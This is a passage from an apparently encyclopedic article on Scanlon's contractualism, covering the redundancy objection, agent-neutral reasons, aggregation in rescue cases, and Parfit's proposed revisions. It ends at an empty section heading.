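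Ridge denies this. Suikkanen reports that in *Contractualism and the new and improved redundancy objection* (2003), Ridge argues that Scanlon should keep the claim that wrongness provides a reason. Ruth's agony is her reason for rejecting the principle, but it isn't a reason for Carl in the same way. If wrongness gave him no reason either, nothing in the theory would connect her objection to his decision. Suikkanen describes two things Carl's reason might be. One is that refraining would acknowledge Ruth as someone who can assess reasons, rather than an object for his amusement. The other is that torturing her would show everyone else that he is unwilling to live with them on terms that all could accept.

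It may seem chilling to refrain from torture for such reasons. Hieronymi replies that wrongness needn't be the most important reason in every case. On one account of etiquette, the reason to avoid bad manners in general is that they upset social expectations, but a particular lapse may matter much more because it also shows ingratitude. She says that someone who refrained from torturing babies mainly because it was wrong in Scanlon's sense would be monstrous. So she can accept that Ruth's agony ought to weigh heavily with Carl in its own right. But Ridge's argument then needs more care, because it began from the claim that Ruth's agony was not Carl's reason.

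### Whether Carl already has a reason

Suikkanen sympathises with Ridge but sees a gap here. Ruth's agony may also be an agent-neutral reason for everyone, because we all seem to have reason to reduce suffering. Carl can easily act on this reason by not torturing her. The same pain would then give Ruth an agent-relative reason to reject the principle and Carl an agent-neutral reason to refrain, so contractualism would again look unnecessary.

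One reply is that the neutral reason is too weak. Borrowing a point from Joshua Gert, Suikkanen says that it is rational to give money to a charity that reduces torture, but at least as rational to spend the money on seeing a film. Carl's reason not to torture Ruth is much stronger. If the pleasure of seeing a film can outweigh the reason to reduce suffering, something else must explain why an evening's fun can't outweigh the reason against torturing people.

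This works against a critic who thinks that all neutral reasons are reasons to promote some goal. But a reason can be neutral in form without being a reason to promote a goal, like the reason against violent assault. Carl may have a strong reason not to do something simply because it would be torture. This reason can be stated without referring to him, it is much stronger than his reason to give to charity, and he seems to have it whatever Ruth could reject. Followers of W. D. Ross, such as McNaughton and Rawling, would take some such reasons as basic. Ridge's defence of Scanlon succeeds only if the reason depends on what Ruth could reasonably reject, and whether the reason is relative or neutral doesn't settle that.

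Suikkanen's other reply is that an act can be wrong even when the harm that would justify rejecting a principle never occurs. A drunk driver who gets home safely has hurt nobody, but he has still done wrong, because people would have strong reason to reject a principle that permitted drunk driving. The critics can answer that he put people at risk, and that the risk was already a reason not to drive. The same answer applies to attempted murder, another of Suikkanen's examples.

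A better example is reading a letter over a stranger's shoulder, which may not affect her, although a principle permitting it would take away everyone's privacy. Hieronymi uses considerations like this to argue that contractualism can change the verdict about what we have most reason to do. In an example she quotes from Scanlon, someone who lived in a desert and accepted a principle requiring him to feed every stranger who came by would have to take this into account whenever he went shopping, a burden that doesn't come from any single meal.

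This defence relies on the difference between the effects of an act and the effects of a principle. That difference would remain even if some of the grounds for rejection were agent-neutral, so the defence doesn't require them to be agent-relative.

### Comparing the objections

Ridge's reply concerns the grounds on which people object. Tamra Frei argued in 2009 that the redundancy problem may return when we compare those grounds. Paletta (2014), in *The Structural Competence of Contractualism*, quotes her point that if agent-neutral considerations decide which objection is strongest, the charge of redundancy "has been merely pushed back a level". Suppose Ruth's objection beats Carl's because an impartial observer would think agony worse than boredom. A critic can say that this impartial comparison explains why the torture is wrong, and that the contractualist procedure only applies it.

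Philip Pettit makes a similar complaint. He thinks that if quite different principles all survive the test, they must have something in common, such as securing a certain level of happiness for the worst off, and that this would be the true moral standard. Frei finds that Scanlon avoids such a standard by leaving the comparison to an intuitive judgement about which reason is weightier. Her title states her conclusion that Scanlon is not a contractualist. On this reading, he escapes redundancy by giving up the idea that the contract settles anything.

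Paletta replies to Pettit that contractualists have no single scale. A judge who favours his own family in court is acting on a principle that others could reasonably reject, but they may have no good objection if he favours his family at home. We also can't identify the worst off independently, because they are the people with the strongest objection to the principle. For example, if a man sleeps with his best friend's fiancée, it doesn't matter which of the two men is richer.

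According to Suikkanen, the comparison also rests on more than intuition. We can correct people who misjudge what life under a principle would be like. For example, a demanding duty to help strangers may sound unbearably intrusive until we remember that taxes and fire departments already provide much of that help. We can also ask people to be consistent. If Carl dismisses a kind of complaint when Ruth makes it, he can't rely on it himself.

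Frei's worry about agent-neutral considerations can also be answered without settling how many scales there are. An observer can judge that Ruth's reason to avoid agony is stronger than Carl's reason to seek amusement without having either reason, just as a stranger can see that a father has a special reason to save his daughter. This impartial judgement compares relative reasons and doesn't add a neutral one. It is harder to explain why the person with the stronger objection should prevail. Scanlon answers that we have reason to live on terms we can justify to each person, which is where his theory starts. Critics may think this starting point is itself a moral judgement, but it isn't the judgement that agony is bad.

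### What admitting neutral grounds would bring back

Ridge's concession covers only a theory on which the grounds for rejection must be agent-neutral. Admitting some neutral grounds alongside the relative ones might also seem to bring the objection back. If people could reject a principle because it would make the world worse, the person about to act would already have that reason against the act. Contractualists who give neutral reasons a role would then have to accept the redundancy objection, but how much of the theory would become redundant depends on the role neutral reasons play in a particular case.

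Suppose Scanlon allowed neutral grounds for rejection, so that a bystander could cite the badness of suffering to reject the principle that permits Carl to torture Ruth. Ruth's own objection would still be enough to defeat the principle, and Carl would still have to justify himself to her. The critics could say that Carl also has a neutral reason to refrain, but they can say that already, because Scanlon's restriction only stops people from using neutral reasons as grounds for rejection. So allowing neutral grounds changes very little in a case that a personal objection already decides.

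The result is different if a neutral reason decides the case alone. Nobody has a personal objection if the last person who knows about a remote canyon blows it up for fun. If we could reject a principle permitting this because the canyon is magnificent, the test would seem to add nothing, since its magnificence was already a reason not to blow it up. Blackburn's question about the detour is hard to answer in this case.

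Even so, a neutral ground may concern the effects of a principle rather than those of an act. If a visitor to a remote beach with thousands of fossils wants to pocket one, the value of the fossil bed gives her hardly any reason to leave it. But if everyone felt free to take one, the bed would disappear, so its value is a strong ground for rejecting a principle that allows this. The test then explains why she shouldn't take even one. A rule consequentialist could give a similar explanation, so contractualism would be less distinctive, but not redundant.

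Neutral reasons might also break a tie between personal ones. Suppose a council has to lay a pipe through either Dev's garden or Lena's. The disruption would be the same for both, but digging in Lena's garden would kill a thousand-year-old yew, which neither of them cares about. If neutral grounds count, Dev can't reject a principle that spares the tree. The yew's value gives the council a reason independently of contractualism, but it settles the matter only because the personal objections are equal. Contractualism still explains why those objections matter to the council, and only the tie-break is explained without it.

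Admitting some agent-neutral reasons would therefore not make contractualism redundant everywhere, but the risk of redundancy grows with the number of cases those reasons decide. If the total badness of an outcome were a ground for rejecting a principle and could outweigh any personal objection, it would decide nearly every case, and the reasons people have on their own behalf would hardly matter.

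### How far the defence depends on the account of the distinction

Ridge's 2001 definition relies on a pronoun, so it has the same weakness as Pettit's account. If Ruth's name can replace "me", her ground for rejection counts as neutral, and a critic could say that Carl has that reason too. The defence is therefore safer if it uses Nagel's formula or Ridge's later default principles, which make her ground relative however she words it.

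But even a ground clearly relative in form would not be enough for his purpose. If every relative reason had a neutral counterpart, as Nagel once held, and the counterparts were equally strong, Ruth's ground would be relative, but Carl would still have an equally strong reason to refrain, whether or not he needed to justify himself to her. On Löschke's view, Ruth's agony is a reason for everyone but a stronger one for her, so contractualism would only have to explain why it should weigh more heavily with Carl than it otherwise would. Contractualism would have the most to explain if Ruth's agony gave Carl no reason at all apart from his need to justify himself to her, but few people would believe that about pain.

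## Saving the greater number without agent-neutral reasons

Contractualism has trouble with numbers because an agent-neutral reason seems to give the right answer easily. Doggett (2009), in *What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon’s Arguments Against Taurek*, describes three strangers, Alan, Bob and Christine, who will all die unless somebody helps them. Suppose the tide is about to cover two rocks, with Alan on one and Bob and Christine on the other, and a rescuer in a boat can reach only one in time. All three have equally long lives ahead of them, and the rescue would be almost no burden to her. Most people think she ought to save Bob and Christine.

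If everyone has a reason to prevent deaths, the rescuer has more reason to prevent two than one. But Scanlon can't use this explanation, since on his view people may reject a principle only for their own personal reasons. Bob has such a reason, because he would drown if the rescuer went to Alan's rock. He can't also object that Christine would drown, since that wouldn't happen to him. Alan would drown if the rescuer went to Bob and Christine's rock, so his reason is just as strong as Bob's or Christine's. If we compare people's reasons one against one, nobody has a stronger objection than anybody else, and the number of people on each rock makes no difference.

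According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this seems to lead to tossing a coin, because a toss gives each person an even chance of survival and any other method gives somebody less. A toss therefore looks like the only method that nobody can reasonably reject. John Taurek had already recommended a coin toss in 1977, without relying on contractualism. Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, gives Taurek's argument that we treat people with equal concern and respect only if we give each of them an equal and positive chance, and that a rule of saving the greater number gives the lone stranger no chance.

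Comparing people one against one also causes a problem that doesn't depend on intuitions about saving drowning strangers. In *Skepticism about Saving the Greater Number*, Otsuka imagines four people who have lost the use of all their limbs, and someone with three pills to give them. For each of the first three people, one pill would restore both arms and further pills would do nothing. The fourth person would regain one limb with each pill, up to three.

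Each pill given to the fourth person restores one of his limbs and deprives someone else of two. If we judge each pill by comparing these two people, giving him none is best, then one, then two, then all three. But if we compare giving him all three directly with giving him none, he stands to regain three limbs and each of the others only two. His claim is therefore stronger than any other single person's, and giving him all three is better than giving him none. These rankings form a cycle, so whatever the person with the pills does, she ought to have done something else. Otsuka thinks this also threatened Scanlon's 1998 position, even though Scanlon believed in saving the greater number.

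### The tie-breaking argument

Scanlon's 1998 argument starts from a case in which only Alan and Bob are in danger, and the rescuer must save one of them but may choose either. If Christine is also on Bob's rock and a principle still allows the rescuer to go to either rock, she can decide as if Christine were not there. Alan's danger makes a difference, because without him the rescuer would have to go to the other rock, and Bob's makes a difference because it balances Alan's. Christine could complain that hers makes none, although her life matters as much as theirs. Scanlon concluded that the reason to save her must at least be able to break the tie.

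This looks like a personal objection, because Christine is complaining about how the principle treats her. But a weighted lottery would also take her into account, since her presence could raise the chance of a rescue on her rock from a half to two thirds. Scanlon answered that a strong reason to save Christine is a reason to go and get her, not to improve her odds. He thought the rescuer has already given full weight to Alan's life by balancing it against Bob's, so she has no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding a lottery.

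Doggett objects that Christine makes a difference even if the rescuer may go to either rock, because the rescuer may save her and must do so if he or she goes to Bob's rock. Christine's presence doesn't affect which rock the rescuer must go to. But on Scanlon's view, if a fourth stranger, Diane, joins Bob and Christine, her presence doesn't affect this either, since the rescuer already had to go to their rock. If this is no injustice to Diane, it is hard to see why the permissive principle must be unjust to Christine.

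Otsuka raised a more fundamental objection, which Scanlon accepted in his 2025 paper. Bob and Christine each have a personal reason to reject a principle that lets the rescuer save Alan. But Alan has an equally strong reason to be saved, so their reasons defeat his only when combined, and no one person has the combined reason. Scanlon now says that Christine's complaint about making no difference is a complaint about the method of comparing people one against one, not a further personal reason.

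### Adding up reasons within one person's deliberation

In 1998 Scanlon thought the problem was a conflict with common sense. He now thinks he underestimated it, because a principle that lets the rescuer save the smaller group also conflicts with the basic idea of contractualism, which is that moral standards must take everyone's reasons into account. He blames this conflict on the one-against-one rule, which compared each person's reason for rejecting a principle with only the strongest reason on the other side.

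Scanlon's new argument relies on the fact that one person's reasons can add up even when they come from different people. His example is a father deciding whether to go home early or stay and work on a paper. His wife would like help with a project, and his daughter would like him to listen to her music practice. Both are reasons for him to go home, and together they may make the difference between going and staying.

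Alan is in a similar position when he considers rejecting a principle that permits the rescuer to save Bob and Christine. His reason for rejecting it is that he would drown. But he must also consider that if he rejects it, Bob will drown and Christine will drown. Alan must take each of these deaths into account, so nobody has to combine them into one large evil. Comparing his reason with only one of them would be like the father thinking only about his daughter.

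Scanlon uses an idea from the philosophers Frances Kamm and Rahul Kumar to explain why two such reasons defeat Alan's one. Equivalent reasons *counterbalance* each other, so Alan's reason to be saved counterbalances Bob's. Alan then has no uncounterbalanced reason for rejecting the principle, while Christine's reason still counts against rejecting it. He therefore can't reasonably reject it, and the rescuer may save Bob and Christine.

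Kumar's word for this was "neutralize", which suggests that the reason to save Bob disappears. Doggett finds that very odd, since the danger to Christine can hardly remove the reason to save Bob. Kamm prefers to say that the reasons are balanced, and Scanlon agrees, because a balanced reason is still a reason. For Scanlon, counterbalancing describes only the part a reason plays in deciding whether someone can reject a principle. Kamm's *Aggregation and two moral methods* (2005) returned to balancing and tie-breaking in light of Otsuka's criticism.

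### Four people against three

The argument so far shows that the rescuer may save the larger group, but not that she must. To show that she must, Scanlon has to find someone in the larger group who can reject a principle permitting her to save the smaller one. His example has W, X, Y and Z on one rock and A, B and C on the other.

W's reason for rejecting the principle is that she would drown. The reasons of A, B and C count against rejecting it, and they add up, just as Bob's and Christine's did for Alan. X, Y and Z would drown too, but W can't reject the principle for their reasons, because those reasons aren't her own. So it seems that W has one reason for rejecting the principle and three against rejecting it, and therefore can't reasonably reject it.

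Scanlon's solution is to look again at the cost of rejecting it. If W rejects the principle, A, B and C will drown, but X, Y and Z will live. Both effects bear on how much her rejection would cost other people. The reasons of X, Y and Z counterbalance those of A, B and C, so nothing remains to set against W's own reason, and she can reasonably reject the principle. X, Y and Z can each reject it in the same way. The table applies the method to both groups:

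| | A, one of the three | W, one of the four |
|---|---|---|
| **Principle she might reject** | The rescuer may save the four | The rescuer may save the three |
| **Her reason for rejecting it** | She would drown | She would drown |
| **What counts against rejecting it** | W, X, Y and Z would drown | A, B and C would drown |
| **What reduces that cost** | B and C would live | X, Y and Z would live |
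| **What remains against her reason** | Two people's reasons | Nobody's |
| **Can she reasonably reject it?** | No | Yes |

If there were three people on each rock, everyone would still face one opposing reason exactly as strong as their own, so the rescuer could go to either rock.

Scanlon accepts that this makes contractualist justification asymmetrical, because reasons against rejecting a principle add up but reasons for rejecting it don't. The reasons of X, Y and Z can weaken W's objection, but they can't become part of it.

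The asymmetry doesn't seem to change the verdict in cases like this one, since W can reject the principle exactly when her group is larger, which is also the result of counting lives. But it does change the explanation. The other people on her rock don't strengthen W's objection to drowning. Her objection becomes sufficient because there is less opposing it. Anscombe titled her 1967 paper on the subject "Who is Wronged?", and Scanlon can answer that a rescuer who saves the three wrongs each of the four, since each could reject any principle that permits it. Kamm had remarked that failing to save the larger group is a greater wrong the more it outnumbers the smaller one. For Scanlon, this is because the rescuer wrongs more people.

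The same method also seems to rule out a weighted lottery. With four people on one rock and three on the other, a lottery weighted by numbers would give each of the four a 4/7 chance of survival and each of the three a 3/7 chance. If the rescuer always saves the four instead, each of them gains a 3/7 chance and each of the three loses a 3/7 chance. Each person therefore has the same amount at stake, and by the same counting W can reject a principle permitting the lottery. Supporters of lotteries would have to say that A has a further personal objection that W doesn't, because A is given no chance at all.

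### Unequal harms and the question of relevance

All of this assumes that everyone has an equally strong reason to be saved. Scanlon notes that this assumption would fail if, for example, the people on one rock were much younger and so had more to lose. The reasoning also doesn't yet cover choices between different kinds of harm, such as saving one person from death or several others from paraplegia.

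Extending the argument would require a judgement about how many cases of paraplegia counterbalance one death. Suppose, for illustration, that the number is ten, and that the rescuer can save either one person from death or eleven from paraplegia. One of the eleven could reject a principle that permits saving the one person, because the reasons of the other ten counterbalance the death and hers remains. Scanlon admits that he knows of no satisfactory general account of when many lesser burdens outweigh a few greater ones. He points out that every theory has this difficulty, and that contractualism requires only a judgement of whether a given reason is sufficient against a given set of opposing reasons, while total utilitarianism requires a precise measure of everyone's happiness.

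Otsuka's pills case shows why contractualists need a judgement of this kind. If the three people who would each regain two limbs can together outweigh the one who would regain three, it is no longer better to give him all the pills than to give him none, and the ranking is no longer circular. But an argument that covers only equal harms can't establish that they outweigh him.

Small harms raise the opposite problem, that they can count for too much. In another of Doggett's cases, Fred needs all of a medicine to survive. George needs slightly less, and what is left over would save Helga from losing a finger. Doggett thinks it obvious that we may save Fred, and that Kamm and Scanlon would agree. But under Scanlon's method, Helga could object to a principle that permits saving Fred because she would lose a finger. Fred's death counts against her objection, but George's equal reason to be saved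 counterbalances Fred's, which leaves nothing against Helga's. She could therefore reject the principle, and we would have to save George because doing so also saves her finger. Fred's and George's reasons are exactly equal, so refusing to compare unequal harms doesn't avoid this result. We need some ground for leaving Helga's reason out.

In 1998 Scanlon suggested that we should count numbers only where the lesser harm is serious enough to be "relevant" to the greater one, as paraplegia is to death but a headache is not. Philosophers call such views limited aggregation. Steuwer (2020), in *Aggregation, Balancing, and Respect for the Claims of Individuals*, describes the two judgements these views are meant to reconcile, that numbers count when people face equal or similar harms and that a very large number of minor harms doesn't outweigh a few grave ones. Doggett asks how big a loss has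 to be to count, and suspects that we call it big enough only when we already think we ought to save the larger group.

Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, similarly complains that Scanlon appealed to relevance without saying what it was, and tries to explain it. Zhang imagines a stamp collector who needs $900 for a rare stamp and could get it by hastening the death of a rich uncle. Improving a stamp collection is normally a reason to do something, but it isn't even a weak reason to let someone die. The value of the uncle's life *disables* the reason, much as a defeater does in the holist's examples. On Zhang's view, a person's interest in avoiding a headache likewise provides no reason when it conflicts with somebody else's life, so there are no reasons to add up, however many headaches there are. The interest in avoiding paraplegia is weaker than the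 interest in avoiding death, but it still provides a reason.

Scanlon's 2025 paper treats the Transmitter Room similarly. He now thinks he was wrong to protect Jones, the man receiving the electric shocks, by forbidding all adding across people, and that he should have asked whether the viewers' reasons were relevant. Their relevance depends on what the company owes the viewers as well as on how small their pleasure is. The company has led them to expect an uninterrupted match, and some may have paid for it, so it normally owes them one. But, as with promises, a serious enough need can justify an exception. Jones's pain is clearly sufficient reason to disappoint the viewers, so the company's obligation to them lapses, and there are no reasons of this kind to add up. If even paying viewers have no relevant claim, neither do strangers who would merely have enjoyed the match.

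When the company schedules routine maintenance, by contrast, its obligations to the viewers still hold. The number of viewers then matters, so the company should choose a time that disturbs as few of them as possible. Interrupting the same match can therefore be relevant to one decision and irrelevant to another.

Scanlon concludes that relevance is "broadly speaking a moral question", because it depends on the decision and how the people are related as well as the size of the benefit. He thinks this isn't circular as long as contractualism can settle questions of relevance itself. In the Transmitter Room it can, by asking whether people could reject a principle on which the company's assurance gives way to Jones's pain. But Scanlon allows that it may not be able to in general, and that the moral character of relevance weakens the theory's power to explain. Helga's finger is a harder case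 than the Transmitter Room, because nobody has promised her anything. To show that her loss is irrelevant, a contractualist would need to know what strangers owe each other in such a case, which the test was meant to tell us.

### Doing more good without wronging anyone

A contractualist could avoid most of this by keeping the one-against-one comparison and accepting that it ends in a tie. Scanlon describes such a "hybrid" view, which he attributes to Véronique Munoz-Dardé. On this view the rescuer wrongs nobody, whichever rock she goes to, but she ought to go to the larger group because that produces the most good. Doggett reports that in 2005 Munoz-Dardé thought it permissible to save the smaller group in at least some such cases.

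The hybrid view uses an agent-neutral reason openly, but outside the contractualist test. This makes it much simpler than Scanlon's argument. It also handles Jones's case well, because his objection is stronger than any viewer's, so there is no tie for the total enjoyment to break. But it can't explain why we should save a large number of people from paraplegia instead of one person from death. The person facing death has the stronger objection in every comparison, so the greater good never counts.

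The hybrid view also changes what is wrong with saving the smaller group. Suppose the rescuer goes to Alan's rock on a whim, and four people drown on the other. On this view, none of the four has a complaint, and her mistake is like that of somebody who lets a canyon be flooded for no good reason. Many people would say that the four have a complaint of their own. Zhang adds that a duty to help other people is central to what we owe to each other. A theory of what we owe to each other is incomplete within its own subject if it has to appeal to impersonal goodness to settle the question.

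### Whether agent-neutral reasons return

Scanlon's argument ends with an agent-neutral reason. If any acceptable principle must require the rescuer to save the larger group, then the fact that more people would live is a reason for her, and for anybody else in the boat, to go to that rock. This is no more a problem for contractualism than it was when Ruth's objection gave everyone a reason not to torture her. Zhang distinguishes our grounds for justifying a principle from what the principle requires us to consider. People can have purely personal reasons for wanting rescuers to consider how many they can save.

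The difficult question is whether the argument also starts from agent-neutral reasons. W's ground for rejecting the principle is that *she* would drown, which is relative. But she also has to consider that A would drown, and so would anybody else in her position. In Nagel's notation, with K for a principle, this looks like:

- ∀p ∀K (rejecting K would leave someone to drown → p has reason not to reject K)

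There is no p to the left of the arrow, so the reason is neutral in form. A contractualist could reply that A's death counts for W only because W wants to live on terms that she herself can justify to A, which would put p back on the left. The new argument doesn't depend on whether this reply is right, since only reasons *for* rejecting a principle have to be personal.

The reasons of X, Y and Z are more troublesome. If W were alone on her rock, she couldn't reject the principle, but with the other three beside her she can. Whether her objection succeeds therefore depends on reasons that aren't hers. Otsuka complained that the tie-breaking argument relied on the claim of a group, and a critic could say that the new argument does the same less openly. Scanlon replies that reducing the opposition to an objection is different from adding to the objection. This difference affects who can complain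 and about what, but not which group the rescuer must save.

Even so, the argument doesn't rely on the goodness of outcomes. Suppose Alan is on one rock and Bob is on the other with a stray dog. If suffering gives everyone a reason to prevent it, the dog should tip the balance towards Bob's rock. On Scanlon's argument it can't, because animals fall outside the test. Only people's own reasons count, and only if they are relevant to the decision. An impersonal total would include the dog, the headaches and the viewers' enjoyment.

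So Scanlon can account for saving the greater number without letting anyone reject a principle on impersonal grounds. But his argument depends on letting considerations that could never be W's grounds for rejection affect whether her ground is sufficient. If the reasons of X, Y and Z can do this, contractualists need to explain why the value of a canyon, or the badness of an animal's pain, could not.

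## Parfit's proposal to admit impersonal reasons

Derek Parfit thought that Scanlon should drop both restrictions, so that people could reject a principle on impersonal grounds or on behalf of a group. He argued for this in *On What Matters* (2011) and again in a 2016 talk in Bern, published posthumously as *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* (2021). Parfit admired Scanlon's theory and meant these changes to improve it. In the talk he calls *What We Owe to Each Other* the best book on ethics published in the twentieth century.

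### Jack's forty years

Parfit argues against the individualist restriction with two cases in which doctors must choose whom to treat. Jack and several other people are 25 and have conditions that will shorten their lives. The table gives the ages at which they would die.

| | No treatment | Treatment for Jack | The other treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Case One** | Jack 30, the others 70 | Jack 70, the others 70 | Jack 30, the others 75 |
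| **Case Two** | Everyone 30 | Jack 70, the others 30 | Everyone 35 |

In Case One, Scanlon's original theory favours Jack however many other people there are, because he would lose 40 years and nobody else would lose more than five. Parfit thinks this is too extreme if there are very many others, but fairly plausible if there are eight, twelve or twenty. Even then, he thinks the theory gives the wrong explanation, since we should treat Jack because he would otherwise die at 30 while the others lived to 70, not because he would benefit more.

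In Case Two, everyone starts equally badly off. Jack still has the most to lose, so if we compare people in pairs, he still gets his 40 years, even if the other treatment would give five years each to him and a million others. Parfit calls this conclusion clearly false. Parfit would choose the treatment that helps everyone even if there were only seven others, or perhaps fewer.

This case relies on the intuition that, among people who are equally badly off, it matters how many we help. Parfit agrees with Scanlon that utilitarians go wrong when they would leave Jones in pain so that enough people can watch a football match. But he thinks they are entitled to add up the benefits, and that their mistake is to ignore who receives them. He would therefore give more weight to what he calls the Contractualist Priority View, on which people have stronger grounds for rejecting a principle the worse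 off they are.

Without the individualist restriction, one of the others in Case Two could speak for the whole group. She could reject a principle that gave Jack his 40 years, on the ground that the others are as badly off as he is and would together gain more. In *Responses*, Parfit (2017) gives a simpler example, in which a principle requires doctors to give one person 20 more years of life instead of giving five more years to each of a thousand people. He argues that the thousand could reject this principle because together they would lose 5,000 years.

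The appeal to a greater total doesn't fit his smallest numbers, though. Both treatments in Case Two take Jack to at least 35, so the choice is between giving him the years from 35 to 70 and giving each of the others the years from 30 to 35. Seven others would together gain 35 years, the same as Jack, and six would gain only 30. If six are enough, it must be partly because they would otherwise die younger than Jack, so the group's claim has to depend on both adding benefits and giving priority to the worse off.

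Scanlon now accepts that numbers count, as his argument about the two rocks shows, but he thinks this is consistent with the individualist restriction, properly understood. On his revised method, one of the others in Case Two would cite only her own five years. The other people's losses would reduce the burden of her rejecting the principle, and might reduce it enough to make her rejection reasonable. So Case Two is a strong objection to comparing people one against one, but a weaker one to requiring each person to object on her own behalf.

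### A policy that is worse for nobody

Parfit's main case against the impersonalist restriction is a choice between two energy policies. The policy he calls selfish would be somewhat better for people alive now but would greatly lower the quality of life more than a century from now, though people then would still have lives worth living.

It seems natural to say that the selfish policy would be bad for those future people, but it may not be. Each of us grew from a particular egg and sperm, and a large change in how people live affects who meets whom and when they have children. After a century or more, the people alive under one policy might all be different from the people who would have lived under the other. To find a personal ground for rejecting a principle that permits the selfish policy, we would have to find somebody with a complaint:

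- The people who will live under the selfish policy can't say that it burdened them, since their lives are worth living and they wouldn't have existed without it.
- The people who would have lived under the better policy will never exist if we choose the selfish one, and Parfit thinks we can't appeal to the objections of merely possible people.
- People alive now would gain from the selfish policy.

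So nobody seems to have a personal ground for rejecting the principle, yet the lower quality of life seems to be a strong reason against the policy and may make it wrong. Intuitively, one outcome can be much worse than another even if it is worse for no one.

If Scanlon dropped the impersonalist restriction, anyone alive now could reject the principle because it would make things go much worse. With K for a principle, the general claim is:

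- ∀p ∀K (living under K would make things go much worse → p has reason to reject K)

No p appears to the left of the arrow, so this ground is agent-neutral in form. It is also neutral as a goal, because it gives everyone a reason to bring about the better future.

Parfit thinks the change would make little difference elsewhere. Outcomes are bad mostly because of their effects on people's well-being, and people can object to those effects directly. In Parfit's 2017 version, people could appeal to the badness of outcomes in special cases like the energy policies, but in other cases they would still have to cite the burdens on themselves and others.

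Some contractualists think they can condemn such choices without impersonal grounds. Katz, in *Contractualism, person-affecting wrongness and the non-identity problem*, discusses their argument through a smaller example. Wilma could take a daily pill for two months before conceiving, which would reduce a high risk of having a blind child to an average one. She doesn't bother, and she has a blind daughter, Pebbles, who is happy to be alive. If Wilma had waited, she would have had a different child. The contractualists argue that we justify principles to types of people, such as children, and not to particular individuals. Anyone in the position of a child has reason to object to a principle that allows parents to be so careless, whichever child that turns out to be.

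Katz agrees that this argument can show that Wilma acted wrongly, but denies that it shows she wronged Pebbles. The actual Pebbles has to consider the good things in her life as well as her blindness, and she could reasonably find Wilma's choice justifiable. This is awkward for Scanlon, whose theory is about duties we owe to particular people.

The same argument would allow a person living in 2150, whoever that turns out to be, to reject the principle that permits the selfish policy. It has the same problem, because the policy would wrong no actual person. Parfit's impersonal ground doesn't identify a victim either, but it has the advantage that it doesn't require us to treat the person living in 2150 as though she could have had a better life, when nobody who will be in that position could have.

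### What wrongness is and what makes acts wrong

Parfit also wanted to change what contractualism is meant to explain. Scanlon presented his formula as an account of what it is for an act to be wrong. Parfit thinks this makes the formula trivial. If "wrong" means "disallowed by a principle that no one could reasonably reject", then the formula amounts only to the claim that acts disallowed by such principles are disallowed by such principles. People could accept this whatever their moral beliefs.

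Parfit thinks Scanlon should instead claim that when such a principle disallows an act, this fact *makes* the act wrong in other senses. It makes the act unjustifiable to others and blameworthy, and gives the agent reason to feel remorse and other people reason to feel indignant. A person could understand this claim and reject it.

Parfit quotes Scanlon's 2004 concession that he could drop his account of the property of wrongness without affecting his other claims. But Scanlon still said in 2025 that contractualism aims to characterise what it is to be right or wrong, because he wants this account to explain why we have reason to take morality seriously.

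The change would remove Scanlon's quickest defence of the impersonalist restriction, that his formula excludes impersonal reasons by definition. Scanlon can define his sense of "wrong" as he likes, but a definition can't show that the badness of an outcome is irrelevant to whether someone deserves blame. Parfit describes two ways Scanlon could respond. He could keep the restriction and say that breaking an unrejectable principle often makes an act wrong, but that preventing a much worse outcome may justify breaking one. Or he could drop the restriction and say that acts are wrong just when they break such principles. Parfit prefers the second option because contractualism would then unify all of the more particular facts that make acts wrong.

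Parfit's version brings back the charge of redundancy. Stratton-Lake answered that charge by distinguishing what makes torturing Ruth wrong, which is her agony, from what it is for the torture to be wrong. On Parfit's version, her agony and the unrejectable principle both make the torture wrong, so critics can ask why we need the principle.

Parfit answers that being disallowed by such a principle may be one of the highest-level properties that make acts wrong, and that other wrong-making properties come under it. Drinking makes it wrong to drive because it makes driving dangerous, and nobody thinks this makes the danger redundant. Similarly, Ruth's agony would make the torture wrong by giving her a strong ground for rejecting any principle that permits it.

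This is a good answer where the test has to compare different people's objections. It is less convincing for the energy policies, because the badness of the future is both what we put into the test and the explanation we get out of it. The test adds only a comparison with the burdens the better policy would place on people now.

### Kantian contractualism

Parfit's changes would bring Scanlon's theory closer to one that Parfit himself developed from Kant. In his Berkeley lectures, *What We Could Rationally Will*, Parfit (2002) states its basic test, that we ought to act on the principles "whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally will". He later called the theory Kantian contractualism.

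To apply the test, each person imagines that she has the power to choose which principles everyone will accept. She knows who she is and what she stands to lose, unlike people behind Rawls's *veil of ignorance*, who choose principles without knowing their own circumstances. She doesn't have to reach an agreement with anyone, so the rich and powerful can't bargain for special advantages. We then look for principles that every person could rationally choose in her own thought experiment.

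A person could rationally choose something if she knows the relevant facts and has sufficient reason to choose it. Hooker (2021), in *Parfit's Final Arguments in Normative Ethics*, lists three kinds of reason that Parfit counts: self-interested reasons, reasons to benefit those close to her, and impartial reasons. An act's wrongness can't be one of her reasons, because the test is meant to determine which acts are wrong. In the lectures, Parfit calls personal reasons agent-relative and reasons that come from impersonal badness agent-neutral. Scanlon lets agent-neutral reasons into his test only indirectly, whereas Parfit counts them from the start.

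Personal reasons still matter. Suppose some people are dividing unowned goods to which no one has a special claim, and the total benefit will be the same however they divide them. A utilitarian who looks only at the total would allow any division, including one that gives someone nothing. Parfit thinks that no one could rationally choose a principle that gives them less than an equal share, so equal division is the only principle that everyone could rationally choose.

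In most cases, however, he thinks that the test supports the principles whose acceptance would make things go best. He calls these principles *optimific*. "Best" here means what everyone has most reason to want from an impartial point of view, and this can depend on how benefits are distributed as well as on their total. His argument is:

1. We ought to act on the principles whose universal acceptance everyone could rationally choose.
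2. Everyone could rationally choose whatever she would have sufficient reason to choose.
3. Everyone would have sufficient reason to choose the optimific principles.
4. There are no other principles that everyone would have sufficient reason to choose.
5. So we ought to act on the optimific principles.

The conclusion is a form of rule consequentialism. To support the fourth step, Parfit supposes that we choose principles significantly worse than the optimific ones. Some people will then lose a great deal. They have personal reasons against these principles because of their own losses, and impartial reasons because things will go much worse for many others, so they couldn't rationally choose these principles.

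Parfit thinks this gives rule consequentialism a better foundation. If the only thing that ultimately matters is how well things go, it is hard to see why people should follow the best rules when breaking one would do more good. On Parfit's theory, breaking the rule may be wrong because it goes against principles that everyone could rationally choose. Contractualism is not redundant, since the goodness of outcomes can't by itself explain why the act is wrong.

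### Whether everyone's impartial reasons suffice

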